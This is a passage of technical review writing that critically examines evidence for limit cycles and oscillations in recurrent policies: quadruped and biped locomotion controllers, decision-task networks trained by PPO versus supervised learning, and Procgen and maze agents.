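Engineers who wanted a dependable rhythm mostly built it into the controller. Szorkovszky, Veenstra and Glette write in *Central pattern generators evolved for real-time adaptation to rhythmic stimuli* (2022) that researchers largely abandoned the early recurrent-network pattern generators in favour of coupled oscillators, each with a limit cycle by design. The source of the rhythm in such a controller is known in advance, unlike in a recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning.

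### A quadruped trained by reinforcement learning

In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) examined a policy for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The policy received 176 observations: 140 depth measurements of the ground, 24 joint angles and joint velocities, nine numbers for the body's motion and orientation, and three commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. Two ordinary layers of 512 and 256 units fed an LSTM with 128 cells, and the policy output 12 joint torques, three for each leg.

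They trained it with a variant of PPO. The reward favoured matching the commanded speeds and penalised knee collisions and abrupt torque changes, among other things. Training included rough terrain, sensor noise, small changes in gravity and friction, and random changes to the body's velocity. The sensors were noisy but always available, which resembles the condition that produced Beer's reflexive controller.

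The policy updated its memory 50 times per second. The robot took 1 to 2.5 strides per second, depending on speed, so a gait cycle lasted 20 to 50 updates. Rush and colleagues plotted the LSTM's cell state in its first three principal components during forward walking at 2 m/s. The cell state traced a smooth ellipse, while the joint torques traced a figure of eight with two sharp bends.

These plots show averages. Random variation in the policy's actions made the strides differ slightly in duration, so Rush and colleagues selected the strides with the most common duration, aligned them at the moment the front right foot left the ground, and averaged them. This removes noise but also removes differences between strides, so an averaged ellipse cannot show how precisely the state returns to its starting point.

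The push test uses a single run. At 1.5 seconds, Rush and colleagues changed the robot's body velocity for one time step while it walked at 2 m/s. The cell state moved roughly perpendicular to its usual path and returned to it within one to two gait cycles. They conclude that the ellipse is a stable limit cycle.

The result is evidence for a limit cycle in the joint system, at least for this one agent and this push, but it does not show that the network has one by itself. The push moved the body, and the LSTM's state changed because the observations changed. Once the body recovered its gait, the observations returned to normal, and even a network with no rhythm of its own would have returned with them, as the one-unit stepper does.

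The rhythm did not come from outside either. Unlike some walking policies, the ANYmal policy received no clock signal, and its commanded speed was constant. Apart from any pattern in the ground, only the robot's own movement could have made its observations vary regularly. That leaves an internal cycle or a closed-loop cycle. Freezing the observations in mid-stride could distinguish them, but Rush and colleagues did not cut off sensing in this study.

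Park and colleagues argued that oscillations help gradients travel across long intervals, but the training procedure makes this a less likely explanation for an internal cycle here. Gradients travelled back through only four updates, or 80 milliseconds, which is between 8 and 20 per cent of a gait cycle, so this advantage could not have favoured a cycle as long as a stride. PPO's estimates of future reward can still favour actions whose rewards come much later, but this does not require a gradient through the memory.

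### Trajectory tangling

The comparison between the smooth ellipse and the figure of eight comes from neuroscience. Russo and co-authors (2018) recorded from monkeys that turned a hand pedal, and measured how tangled the activity was in the motor cortex and in the muscles. Trajectory tangling is high when the state passes through nearly the same place twice but moves in different directions. For a state x(t) with velocity ẋ(t), it is

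Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

The numerator measures how much the velocities at two times differ, and the denominator measures how much the positions differ. The maximum picks out the time t′ that makes this ratio largest for a given time t. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and Rush and colleagues set it to 0.1 times the variance of the data.

For example, when a state moves around the circle (cos t, sin t), the difference between any two velocities is as large as the difference between the positions, so Q cannot exceed 1. Its value is 4/4.1, or about 0.98, everywhere on the circle. The figure of eight (sin t, sin 2t) has the same period and variance, but it passes through the origin twice, with velocity (1, 2) at t = 0 and (−1, 2) at t = π. The squared difference between these velocities is 4 and the distance between the positions is zero,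 so Q = 4/0.1 = 40.

High tangling matters because a system that evolves smoothly under constant input has only one velocity at each state, so its path cannot cross itself. If the path nearly crosses itself, a little noise can push the state onto the wrong branch. Muscle activity can be tangled because the nervous system drives the muscles from outside. Russo and co-authors found low tangling in the motor cortex and often high tangling in the muscles. They also found that artificial networks trained to follow less tangled paths were more robust to noise.

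In the ANYmal policy, the LSTM's cell state was less tangled than the joint torques, both within a single gait and between gaits. Rush and colleagues compared walking forwards with backwards, walking left with right, and turning left with right. They recorded 100 simulated robots for 10 seconds in each of the six conditions. The cell-state paths for opposite movements stayed apart even though the torque paths overlapped.

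Low tangling is compatible with an internal cycle but is not evidence for one, because tangling mainly reflects the shape of the activity, not what sustains it. Two units that copy a sine and a cosine from an outside signal trace a circle, which has low tangling, without generating any rhythm themselves. An LSTM's cell state can also accumulate its input over several steps, which smooths out fast changes and could make its path rounder than that of the torques.

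The match with monkeys was also incomplete. When the monkeys switched from pedalling forwards to pedalling backwards, the muscle activity reversed its direction of rotation but the activity in motor cortex did not. In the robot, both the torques and the cell state reversed. Two loops that rotate in opposite directions would be badly tangled if they overlapped, but the cell state's loops for forward and backward walking occupied different regions of the state space, which prevented this.

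### How the orbit changes with speed

Rush and colleagues then commanded seven forward speeds from 0.8 to 2.0 m/s. The cell state stayed on an ellipse, which grew as the robot walked faster. The speed rose by a factor of 2.5, but the gait frequency rose only from about 1.8 to 2.3 cycles per second, so the stride lengthened from about 0.44 to 0.87 metres. The robot's torques changed in size and shape as well as in timing.

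They also looked for a direction, at right angles to the first two principal components, that separated the seven orbits. Within the next ten components, they chose the direction along which the average activity varied most with speed. Along this axis, the ellipses formed a stack, with each speed at its own level. The same analysis worked for sideways and turning speeds, and independently trained policies had nearly identical structure.

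Some separation is unsurprising, since Rush and colleagues chose the axis to maximise it. The policy also observed the commanded and actual speeds, and a constant change in the input usually moves the average hidden state. The useful finding is that the same hidden state can track both the phase of the stride, through its position around the ellipse, and the speed, through the location of the ellipse.

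In another version, the network also observed the 12 joint torques as feedback from the policy's own actions. This feedback made the network's activity more tangled.

### Fragile and robust quadrupeds

A companion study comes closer to testing the network alone. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained three kinds of controller for the same robot. Two had a 128-cell LSTM, with gradients running back through either 16 updates (LSTM16, 320 milliseconds) or four (LSTM4, 80 milliseconds). The third was a feedforward network with no memory. They trained each kind with and without random pushes, then tested it on flat ground, where they ignored the depth measurements, leaving 36 observations.

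The test applied a sideways force during forward walking, at 17 strengths of up to four times the robot's weight in either direction, for 100 or 200 milliseconds. With 100 robots for each combination, this came to 20,400 trials.

The feedforward network was the most robust when training included no pushes. Among the networks trained with pushes, LSTM16 was the best, and reliably recovered from forces of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other. LSTM4 did worse than the feedforward network, with limits of 2.5 and 1.5 times body weight.

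The forces in training never exceeded 0.23 times body weight along any axis, so Rush and colleagues describe the recovery as adaptation to disturbances an order of magnitude larger. But the training pushes lasted longer, about a second on average, because each had a 2 per cent chance of ending at every step. A test push of 3.5 times body weight for 100 milliseconds delivers only about 1.5 times as much momentum as a one-second training push at the maximum force along one axis, so the generalisation is real but smaller than it looks from force alone.

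The feedforward network walked even though it received no clock and had no hidden state that could sustain an internal cycle. Its rhythm must therefore have been a closed-loop cycle, in which the joint angles and velocities indicated the current point in the stride. So an ANYmal does not need an internal rhythm to walk on flat ground, though an LSTM policy could still develop one.

Rush and colleagues next searched for fixed points of the two LSTMs with the input set to zero, starting from random states. The state here includes the cell state and the LSTM's output, 256 numbers in all.

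| | LSTM16 (robust) | LSTM4 (fragile) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 3 | 7 |
| Stable | 2 | 2 |
| Marginally stable | 0 | 1 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour when told to stand | Stands almost still | Steps in place |

In LSTM16, all three points lay in the middle of the walking orbits. The saddle lay between the two stable points, and its one unstable direction led towards them. When the network started near these points, its state rotated as it settled into one of the two attractors.

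This amounts to the input-freezing test at one particular input. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, states near the central fixed point spiralled outwards onto a cycle, but in LSTM16 the rotation died out. LSTM16's state may therefore tend to rotate but need changing observations to keep rotating.

The LSTM could still have an internal cycle. The plotted runs began near the fixed points, so they could have missed a stable cycle further out. An input of zero also differs from what the LSTM receives while the robot walks at 2 m/s. A stronger test would start from states on the walking orbit and hold the input at values recorded during walking.

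Rush and colleagues report that LSTM4, the fragile controller, stepped in place when all sensory input was zero and the command was to stand. They do not explain whether they held the observations at zero throughout or only started with the robot at rest. Stepping while every observation stayed at zero would show an internal cycle. If the robot only started at rest, the observations would have changed as its joints moved, and the stepping could have been a closed-loop cycle.

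They attribute the stepping to constant terms in the layers before the LSTM, which give the LSTM some input even when every observation is zero. They expect that without those terms, both networks would settle and the robot would stand still. So the fixed points in the table may not be the ones that matter when the robot is standing.

Rush and colleagues conclude that fragile controllers have more fixed points with unstable directions, and that this leads to worse balance. They compare one network of each kind, and the two networks were trained with gradients that ran back over different lengths of time, which could affect the fixed points and the robustness separately. Rush and colleagues also describe the standing behaviour but don't score it. A robot that steps in place is not necessarily closer to falling than one that stands still. Training several networks with each gradient length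 would show whether the number of these fixed points predicts robustness.

### Disturbing the memory instead of the body

In the same study, Rush and colleagues also changed the LSTM's state directly while the robot walked at 2 m/s. Changes along the leading principal components spread to other components and had larger effects than changes along minor ones. The LSTM's activity returned to its usual pattern in less than half a gait cycle. This was faster than the recovery from the push in the first study, perhaps because a push also changes the body's velocity, which the robot then has to correct.

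A change along the state's direction of travel shifted the gait in phase, while a change across that direction hardly affected the gait. A limit cycle with no outside clock should respond this way, so this result is better evidence for a limit cycle in the joint system than the body push alone.

Altering the LSTM's state shifted the gait, which also shows that the memory affects the stride and does not just passively follow the body. The cycle could still be either internal to the network or closed-loop, because the network's output moves the legs in both cases.

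Rush and colleagues also claim in the study's abstract that fragile agents keep walking after their recurrent state is set to zero. They take this as a sign that these agents rely more on their senses and less on memory, but they give no measurements for it in the paper. Resetting the state once would be a weak test for an internal cycle anyway, because a network with such a cycle could start oscillating again from zero.

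Rush and colleagues suggest that LSTM16 recovers better because its memory can register the acceleration caused by a push, which the sensors do not measure. Its 320-millisecond training window covers a 100-millisecond push, while LSTM4's 80-millisecond window does not. In single example runs, the body's acceleration stayed offset for as long as the force lasted, but they say they would need to decode the acceleration from the LSTM to support the idea. If they are right, LSTM16's memory provides information that a single observation lacks, and the rhythm itself may still be generated through the body.

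### The memory of a walking biped

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann et al., 2020) trained LSTM policies in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and transferred them to the real robot. The recurrent policies outperformed memoryless ones in simulation. On the real robot, they consistently outperformed them only if training had varied the simulated physics, because otherwise the recurrent policies adapted too closely to the simulator.

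Rush and colleagues cite this work as one of the few earlier studies to find cyclic activity in a trained controller's memory. As with ANYmal, the cycle could be internal or closed-loop. It could also be a driven cycle if the policy received a clock signal, which designers sometimes add when the reward follows the rhythm of the gait. Stopping the clock and freezing the body's sensor readings in separate runs would distinguish these sources.

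Siekmann and co-authors also found that the memory could encode physical properties of the robot, such as those they had varied in training. These properties stay constant during a walk, while the stride repeats every second or so. A hidden state could store both the properties and the phase of the stride if the phase determined the state's position on the loop and the properties shifted the whole loop, as the commanded speed did in ANYmal.

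## Decision tasks: reinforcement learning compared with supervised learning

In many decision tasks, the network receives a steady stimulus, waits, and reports a choice, and its actions do not alter the stimulus. If the hidden state keeps oscillating, the oscillation must come from the network, whereas a walking robot also receives repeating observations from the movement of its legs. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) report that such oscillations are common after reinforcement learning and rare after supervised learning on the same task. They conclude that the learning algorithm is a main factor in how a network solves a task.

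### Choosing by colour or by motion

The task comes from experiments in which a monkey watches moving coloured dots. A cue indicates whether to judge colour or direction of movement, and the monkey reports the predominant colour or direction with an eye movement. The artificial version replaces the dots with four numbers, A₁ and A₂ for the two colours and B₁ and B₂ for the two directions. The differences A₁ − A₂ and B₁ − B₂ are called coherences, and the cue determines which one is relevant. For example, if A₁ = 0.3, A₂ = 0.7, B₁ = 0.8 and B₂ = 0.2, the correct answer is the second colour when the cue is for colour and the first direction when it is for direction. The stimulus is ambiguous when the relevant coherence is near zero.

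Three of the same researchers described the four stages of a trial in an earlier paper, *Dynamics of recurrent neural networks with piecewise linear activation function* (Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2025).

| Stage | Fixation signal | Stimulus | Context cue | What the network should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | On | Off | On | Choose "fixate" |
| Stimulus | On | On | On | Take in the evidence |
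| Delay | On | Off | On | Remember the answer |
| Decision | Off | Off | On | Report the answer |

The inputs during the delay are the same whatever the stimulus was, so only the hidden state can carry the answer.

Both papers use networks of 250 units with the update

h(t+1) = ReLU(Wh(t) + Uo(t))

where ReLU is the rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. A linear readout gives the probabilities of three actions, "fixate" and the two answers.

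Kononov and colleagues trained networks on this task and on a simpler one with a single pair of stimuli and no context. They trained one group of networks with PPO and the other with supervised learning, using a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct action a low probability. Training stopped when a network reached 95 per cent accuracy. They set the initial recurrent and input weights to random numbers between −δ and δ, and varied δ.

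### Oscillations under ambiguous stimuli

After training, Kononov and colleagues extended the stimulus stage until the hidden state settled into a lasting pattern. In the supervised networks this was almost always a fixed point, while the PPO networks often kept oscillating, especially when the coherences were small. Raising δ made oscillation much more common after PPO but had a negligible effect after supervised learning. The difference appeared on both tasks, though the results are only plotted, with no percentages in the text.

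They describe the PPO networks' solution as a hybrid. While the stimulus is on, the state moves to a position on a surface that represents the two coherences, and it may oscillate there. The state ends up at one of two stable fixed points, which represent the two answers.

The surface is not a continuous attractor, because each point on it corresponds to a different constant input and nothing holds the state in place once the stimulus ends. It also looks tidy partly because of how it was plotted. Kononov and colleagues reduced the hidden state to three dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers, and trained it to make the first two dimensions correlate with the two coherences.

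Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin had already built a two-unit network that shows how such a decision can work without oscillation. It solves the simpler task, and the positions given here come from its published weights. The state settles at (0, 0) if only the first stimulus is present and at (1.74, 0) if only the second is. During the delay, the network has two stable fixed points, at (0, 2.86) and (3.83, 0), and the boundary between their basins runs through a saddle at (2, 1). The two stimuli leave the state on opposite sides of this boundary, so the two resulting states move to different answers during the delay.

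In the large networks, the units fell into four groups. One was silent, one was active for positive values of the relevant coherence, one for negative values, and one for both. In PPO networks, accuracy stayed at chance (50 per cent) until the groups for positive and negative coherence appeared and the network acquired two decision states. Units excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the opposing group, so the more active group tended to suppress the other.

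The two opposing groups were about equal in size after PPO and often unequal after supervised learning. Kononov and colleagues attribute the balance to implicit regularisation, in which training favours certain solutions without an explicit penalty. They also say it makes the networks more robust, but describe no experiment that tests this. The preprint's references are worth checking before use. For example, it cites a 2022 review of attractor networks as Fiete and Wang, while the group's earlier paper cites it as Khona and Fiete.

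### What the eigenvalues establish

Holding a stimulus constant fixes the network's input, so any motion that persists comes from within the network. This is clearer evidence of internal oscillation after reinforcement learning than the ANYmal studies provide.

It is less clear that the oscillations are quasi-periodic, as Kononov and colleagues call them. A ReLU network follows a linear rule while the same units stay active, and its Jacobian is then the matrix of weights between those units. The researchers class an attractor as a stable fixed point if the Jacobian's leading eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and as quasi-periodic if the leading complex pair has magnitude above 1.

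An eigenvalue magnitude above 1 shows that the fixed point of that linear rule is unstable. If the same units stayed active, the state would spiral outwards forever. To stay bounded, it must reach states where a different set of units is active, and the eigenvalues don't describe the dynamics there. Even in a smooth network, where a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation can occur when the magnitude of a complex pair crosses 1, the eigenvalues alone would not determine whether the resulting motion repeats exactly.

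For example, take two ReLU units with a constant input of 1 to the first:

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(1 − 1.8h₂(t)) and h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₁(t))

At the fixed point, both units equal about 0.36 and the eigenvalues are ±1.34i. Almost every starting state leads to an exact four-step cycle through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the criterion above wrongly classifies this network's attractor as quasi-periodic.

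The same pair of eigenvalues can also accompany chaos. Four ReLU units can implement the rule

x(t+1) = 1.8 × min(x(t−1), 1 − x(t−1))

for x between 0 and 1. At the fixed point x = 0.64, the leading eigenvalues are again ±1.34i. But a small difference between two runs grows by a factor of 1.8 every two steps, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.29 per step.

The earlier paper says only that stable quasi-periodic orbits may appear around such an unstable fixed point. It also takes the set of active units from a single moment, and the result can depend on the moment chosen. In the four-step cycle, a snapshot at (1, 1) gives the eigenvalues ±1.34i. At (1, 0), only the first unit is active and its eigenvalue is 0, so the same orbit would look like a stable fixed point.

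The sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent would distinguish quasi-periodic motion, stable exact cycles and chaos. SCYFI, the algorithm that searches for exact cycles, would also work on these networks, because g, the input to the units before the rectifier, follows g(t+1) = W max(g(t), 0) + Uo, which is the form SCYFI requires. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to call these attractors oscillating than quasi-periodic. In the one trajectory that the preprint plots for this purpose, the state settles into a steady rhythm.

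### Do the networks need to oscillate?

An attractor that appears only under a prolonged stimulus may play no part in a normal trial, because the stimulus could end before the state reaches the oscillation or completes one cycle. Reaching the attractor can even impair a network's memory, as it did in *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*. Kononov and colleagues plot one PPO network's oscillation frequency at each coherence. Comparing the corresponding periods with the length of the stimulus in training would show whether the network has time to oscillate.

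Kononov and colleagues favour the view that the oscillations are essential rather than a by-product of training, because they find that oscillation is most common when the evidence is ambiguous and that it correlates with performance. They acknowledge that they have not intervened on the oscillations, and suggest stabilising or disrupting them to see whether the decisions suffer.

The networks trained by reinforcement learning may not need limit cycles, since the supervised networks reached the same 95 per cent accuracy almost entirely with fixed points. The link between limit cycles and ambiguous stimuli may also simply reflect the number of active units. If a strong stimulus silences one of the opposing groups and a weak one leaves both partly active, more units are active for weak stimuli. A larger set of randomly connected units is more likely to have an eigenvalue above 1. The networks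 might then oscillate under ambiguous stimuli without using the oscillation to weigh the evidence. Counting the active units at each coherence would be a first check.

The split between fixed points for decisions and oscillations for evidence isn't strict either. In the earlier paper's example network, the attractor for one of the two answers was classed as quasi-periodic.

### What else differed between the two kinds of training

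Song, Yang and Wang (2017) point out in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* that earlier network models of decision-making and working memory were mostly trained with supervised learning, although animals learn such tasks from rewards. Switching from supervised to reinforcement learning usually changes several things at once.

Kononov and colleagues describe their comparison as one between PPO and Adam, but it is between two objectives. According to the earlier paper, their PPO training also used Adam to adjust the weights, so the optimiser was the same in both cases.

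These objectives constrain the output differently during the stimulus. The supervised target is "fixate" at every step except the final decision step, so any oscillation that disturbs the output during the stimulus increases the loss. In the earlier paper, the PPO networks received a reward of -0.1 for a wrong action during the fixation stage, 1 for a correct answer in the decision stage, and 0 otherwise. If the preprint used the same rewards, its PPO networks could produce any output during the stimulus without penalty, and this is the stage in which the researchers later looked for oscillations. A supervised network could still oscillate without increasing its loss, but only in directions that do not affect the readout.

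PPO also trains the network to estimate future reward, which may influence the hidden state. By contrast, the argument that oscillations help gradients propagate across long intervals applies to both methods, so it does not explain why they differ.

Stopping at 95 per cent accuracy makes the networks comparable in performance but not in how long they trained or how far their weights moved. These differences matter because Kononov and colleagues say that the attractors kept changing long after accuracy levelled off. The ensembles also exclude runs that failed to reach this accuracy, which happened especially with very small or very large δ. If the two methods failed on different initial weights, that would also make the remaining networks differ.

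Given the effect of δ, some PPO networks may simply keep oscillations they had before training. For a large matrix of independent random weights with mean zero, the largest eigenvalue magnitude is roughly the standard deviation of the weights times the square root of the number of units. Here the standard deviation is δ/√3, which gives about 9.1δ for 250 units. This exceeds 1 when δ is above about 0.11, or about 0.15 if only half the units are active. Most eigenvalues of such a matrix are complex, so a network with broad initial weights may well oscillate before training. Supervised training might then remove these oscillations while PPO preserves them.

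In the earlier paper's example, eigenvalues above 1 appeared during training. But a network with two decision points has such an eigenvalue at the saddle between them, whether or not the network oscillates. Measuring how many attractors oscillate before training, at each value of δ, would show how much of the oscillation comes from initialization.

A fairer comparison would vary one factor at a time. One could train supervised networks with a target only at the decision step, or penalise PPO networks for every action other than "fixate" during the stimulus. One could also train supervised networks to copy the action probabilities of a trained PPO network. If the copies settled at fixed points, that would show that the PPO network's behaviour does not require oscillation.

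### Supervised networks that oscillate

Other studies show that supervised learning can readily produce limit cycles. In Pals, Macke and Barak's working-memory task, supervised networks stored each of two stimuli in a separate limit cycle, phase-locked to a reference oscillation. The target output was also an oscillation, which suggests that the networks' solution can depend on details of training other than the learning rule. The study therefore does not show that supervised learning favours cycles in tasks without a rhythm.

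Pals and colleagues found two solutions to their supervised task. In one, the network generates its own oscillation, which locks to the reference, and stores the stimulus in the timing of that oscillation relative to the reference. In the other, the stimulus changes the average activity of the units. The simplest network of this kind has stable fixed points when the reference is absent, and the reference makes the state oscillate around them.

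They trained six networks for each combination of several settings to find out what determines which of the two a network uses. Networks with a linear readout and a penalty on average activity generally stored the stimulus in the timing, while those with a nonlinear readout and no such penalty generally stored it in the average activity. Initial weights that already made the network oscillate favoured timing, and every network with two-dimensional recurrent dynamics that started with such weights used timing alone. Initial weights can therefore have a large effect under supervised learning too, although Kononov and colleagues saw almost none.

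Limit cycles also appear in supervised networks trained on tasks with no rhythm. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes networks of 1,000 units fitted by regression to target signals in a task that required remembering and matching patterns. The researchers stopped each trial at the end of a delay and let the network run on by itself, much as Kononov and colleagues prolonged the stimulus. Some networks approached a stable limit cycle. The journal version, *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, reports fixed points, limit cycles and combinations of the two across different initial weights and training settings.

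The largest study of this kind, *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, covers more than 35,000 networks trained by supervised learning. The networks bridged a delay with either slow points or a limit cycle that reached the response at the right time. Longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. In small networks, requiring 30 milliseconds of silence after the response was enough to make limit cycles the usual solution, although the networks performed about equally well with and without this requirement.

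The researchers explain the effect of the learning rate with two simplified models. If the learning rate is too high, training overshoots and fails. The highest rate that works falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only with the second to third power for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore lowers it by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At a fixed learning rate, a long enough delay can leave the limit cycle as the only solution training can reach.

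They also followed one network that developed slow points, which became a limit cycle later in training. Stopping training earlier would have put this network in a different class. Kononov and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy and list a single learning rate, 0.0003, so their supervised networks may show only part of a wider range of behaviour.

These results show that the choice between reinforcement and supervised learning does not by itself determine whether a network oscillates. With the tasks, objectives and learning rate that Kononov and colleagues used, PPO produced many more oscillating attractors than supervised learning did, and the difference grew with the width of the initial weight distribution. They note that they studied only one kind of task and one algorithm of each type. Nobody appears to have published a replication yet.

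The order of training can also matter. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics in the medial entorhinal cortex* compares networks that learned a timing task with and without shaping, a procedure that introduces a task in easier steps. Limit cycles were prominent only in the networks trained with shaping. Once these networks were fully trained, their state circulated while a cue was off and moved towards a fixed point when the cue came on.

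*Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (Codol et al., 2025) also compares the two kinds of training, but for motor control. It examines which one better explains how the brain learns to control the body and, as its title indicates, favours reinforcement learning. This doesn't replicate the finding about attractors, because a network can resemble the brain with or without limit cycles.

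## Maze and Procgen agents: evidence for cycles

In the decision tasks, the stimulus stayed constant, so any lasting oscillation had to come from the network. Li and colleagues instead studied agents whose input repeats. Each agent plays the same maze or video-game level over and over, and once it has learned a good route, it sees almost the same observations in every episode. Li and colleagues report that the hidden state then settles onto a stable cycle, whatever the training method or architecture, and conclude that recurrent policies trained on episodic tasks consistently converge to limit cycles.

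### Repeated episodes on one level

The mazes are 10×10 grids in which each cell has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked, and Li and colleagues discard any maze without a connected route. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it. Many places look the same, so the agent has to remember where it has been. In the basic set-up, the policy is a GRU trained with evolution strategies.

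A trial consists of several episodes in one maze. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, but its hidden state carries over to the next episode. Training rewards a short path in the last episode, so the best strategy is to explore first, then remember the shortest route and repeat it. Li and colleagues write that the hidden state also carries over when an episode runs out of time, but their pseudocode resets it to zero. If the pseudocode is right, the hidden state carries over only after successful episodes.

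The video games come from Procgen, a benchmark introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). It has 16 games, and a program generates each level from a number called a seed. Li and colleagues focus on games such as CoinRun, Jumper and Heist. The agent receives 64×64-pixel colour images. A convolutional network compresses them and passes the result to a GRU or Mamba, and PPO trains the whole policy. Each trial has two to five episodes on one level. The hidden state again carries over between episodes and resets to zero when the level changes. Some levels are reserved for testing.

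This arrangement is common in meta-reinforcement learning, where training changes the weights slowly over many levels and the hidden state has to adapt quickly to each new level.

### A joint system with jumps

Li and colleagues describe the agent and environment as a hybrid dynamical system, a term for systems that combine ordinary motion with sudden jumps. A bouncing ball is a standard example, because it falls smoothly and then reverses its velocity when it hits the floor. For the maze agent, the ordinary motion is the usual update of the hidden state h together with

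s(t+1) = E(s(t), a(t))

where s is the state of the environment and E is the rule that moves it. At the jump, s becomes s₀, the start of the level, and h stays as it is.

If the agent follows the same 20-step route in every episode, s repeats every 20 steps, but the hidden state may not. For example, an agent that counted its episodes would walk the same route each time with a different hidden state. For the joint system to have a cycle, the hidden state must also repeat, so that the agent's memory at each step of the route is the same from one episode to the next.

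A reset also removes any difference between the environments of two runs. If one agent takes a wrong turn and another does not, both are back at the start of the same maze once each has reached the goal, and only their hidden states can still differ. The task itself therefore guarantees that the environment part of the joint state recovers.

Because the agent moves in discrete steps, a cycle here is an exact k-step cycle. The loops in the plots are lines drawn between separate points.

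### The loops and their stability

Li and colleagues show examples from eight Procgen games, covering both training methods and three architectures (vanilla networks, GRUs and Mambas). For each combination, they plot the hidden state over one late episode on each of three levels. In the leading principal components, the state traces a closed loop that doesn't cross itself, and its period matches the length of the episode.

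The loop shape alone is weak evidence, because the hidden state of an agent that walks from start to goal and then jumps back to the start would trace a loop even if it only reflected the agent's position. The closure error of about 10⁻⁵ is better evidence that the hidden state returns to its earlier value, even though Li and colleagues selected for small errors.

To test stability, they added random noise to the hidden state at one step and let the run continue. In the mazes and most of the games, the disturbed trajectory soon returned to the original loop. However, they plotted both trajectories in the principal components of the undisturbed one, which can hide a remaining difference in other directions. Plotting the distance between the full hidden states over time would show whether such a difference remained.

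Their finite-time Lyapunov exponents, calculated from paired runs of 1,000 steps, do use the full distance. The values were centred below zero for trained agents and positive for random networks.

Whether an untrained network has a positive exponent depends on its random weights. In a vanilla network of 256 units, independent weights with a standard deviation of 0.03 give a largest eigenvalue magnitude of about 0.5, and disturbances die out even without training. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the magnitude is about 1.6 and disturbances can grow. A positive exponent is therefore not typical of untrained networks in general, and the contrast is most useful for judging the effect of training when it compares the same network before and after. An untrained Mamba should not have a positive exponent in the long run if both copies receive the same observations, because Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon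 (2024) proved in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that its state update has no positive exponent, whatever the weights.

A negative exponent also doesn't show that the agent reaches its cycle in time to use it. At −0.01 per step, for example, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 steps but by only 18 per cent over a 20-step episode. Procgen agents train on trials of two to five episodes, so an agent with this exponent would spend much of a short trial still approaching its cycle.

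### Slow recovery in Bossfight and Bigfish

In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the disturbed hidden state wandered for much longer. The Bossfight agent fights an enemy that fires projectiles, and the Bigfish agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Li and colleagues saw partial recovery on some levels, including seed 34 of Bossfight and seed 122 of Bigfish.

The researchers attribute the delay to moving enemies, projectiles and prey, which the agent does not fully control. They add that success in these games depends on reacting to whatever is nearby, so the agent is less likely to settle into a short, repeating sequence of observations and actions.

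The enemy's movement makes a Bossfight episode complicated, but it does not prevent the episode from repeating. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the transitions in every Procgen game are deterministic, so if an agent replays a level with exactly the same actions, the enemy should do exactly the same things.

Moving objects in a Procgen game can amplify an agent's mistake. If noise in the hidden state changes a single action, the projectiles and fish may follow different courses for the rest of the episode, and the network receives unfamiliar observations until the next reset. In a maze, where nothing else moves, a wrong step changes only the agent's position.

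The slow recovery may have a second explanation, because Li and colleagues say that the disturbance left the observation stream "otherwise unchanged". If they replayed the old observations, the enemies could not have reacted to the disturbed agent. The slow recovery would then come from the network itself, which would have to contract only weakly under the observations of these games. Running the test both with replayed observations and in a live environment would distinguish the two explanations.

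### Resets as a periodic drive

Li and colleagues propose a mechanism they call a periodically kicked drive to explain the cycles. Each reset returns the environment to the same start, and an agent with a settled strategy then produces the same observations again, so the network receives a periodic input. If the network also contracts, the theorem proved earlier implies that its hidden state converges to a periodic orbit with the same period as the input.

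They take the name from research on kicked oscillators, which Lin and Young (2010) review in *Dynamics of Periodically-kicked Oscillators*. The resemblance is loose. Lin and Young start with a system that already has a limit cycle, push its state briefly at regular intervals, and let it recover in between. A contracting network has no limit cycle under constant input. A reset also moves the environment without changing the hidden state, and the network receives new observations at every step, not only at the reset.

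The older research also shows that periodic forcing does not always produce a periodic response. In Lin and Young's main example, points at different distances from the limit cycle move round it at different speeds, a property called shear. A kick spreads the points out, and shear spreads them further until contraction pulls them back toward the cycle. The outcome depends largely on the shear divided by the rate of contraction, multiplied by the strength of the kick. When this quantity is small, the state stays on a closed curve. As it grows, stable periodic orbits become common, and then chaos does. Li and colleagues' account therefore needs contraction as well as periodic input.

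### Replaying an episode from 100,000 starting states

If a reset makes the observations repeat, almost any stable network will follow them into a loop, so the loop is little evidence of what the agent has learned. Li and colleagues address this objection with a procedure they call the action-consistency filter.

They first record the observations and actions from one period of an agent's behaviour. They then draw 100,000 random hidden states and feed each one the recorded observations in a loop for 1,000 steps. Finally, they run one more period and check that the hidden state returns to within a threshold of its value at the start of that period, and that the most probable action at every step matches the recorded one.

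Most of the stable orbits fail the second check, and Li and colleagues call these ghost orbits. A ghost orbit follows the recorded observations, but its actions would have led to different observations, so it could not persist in the real environment.

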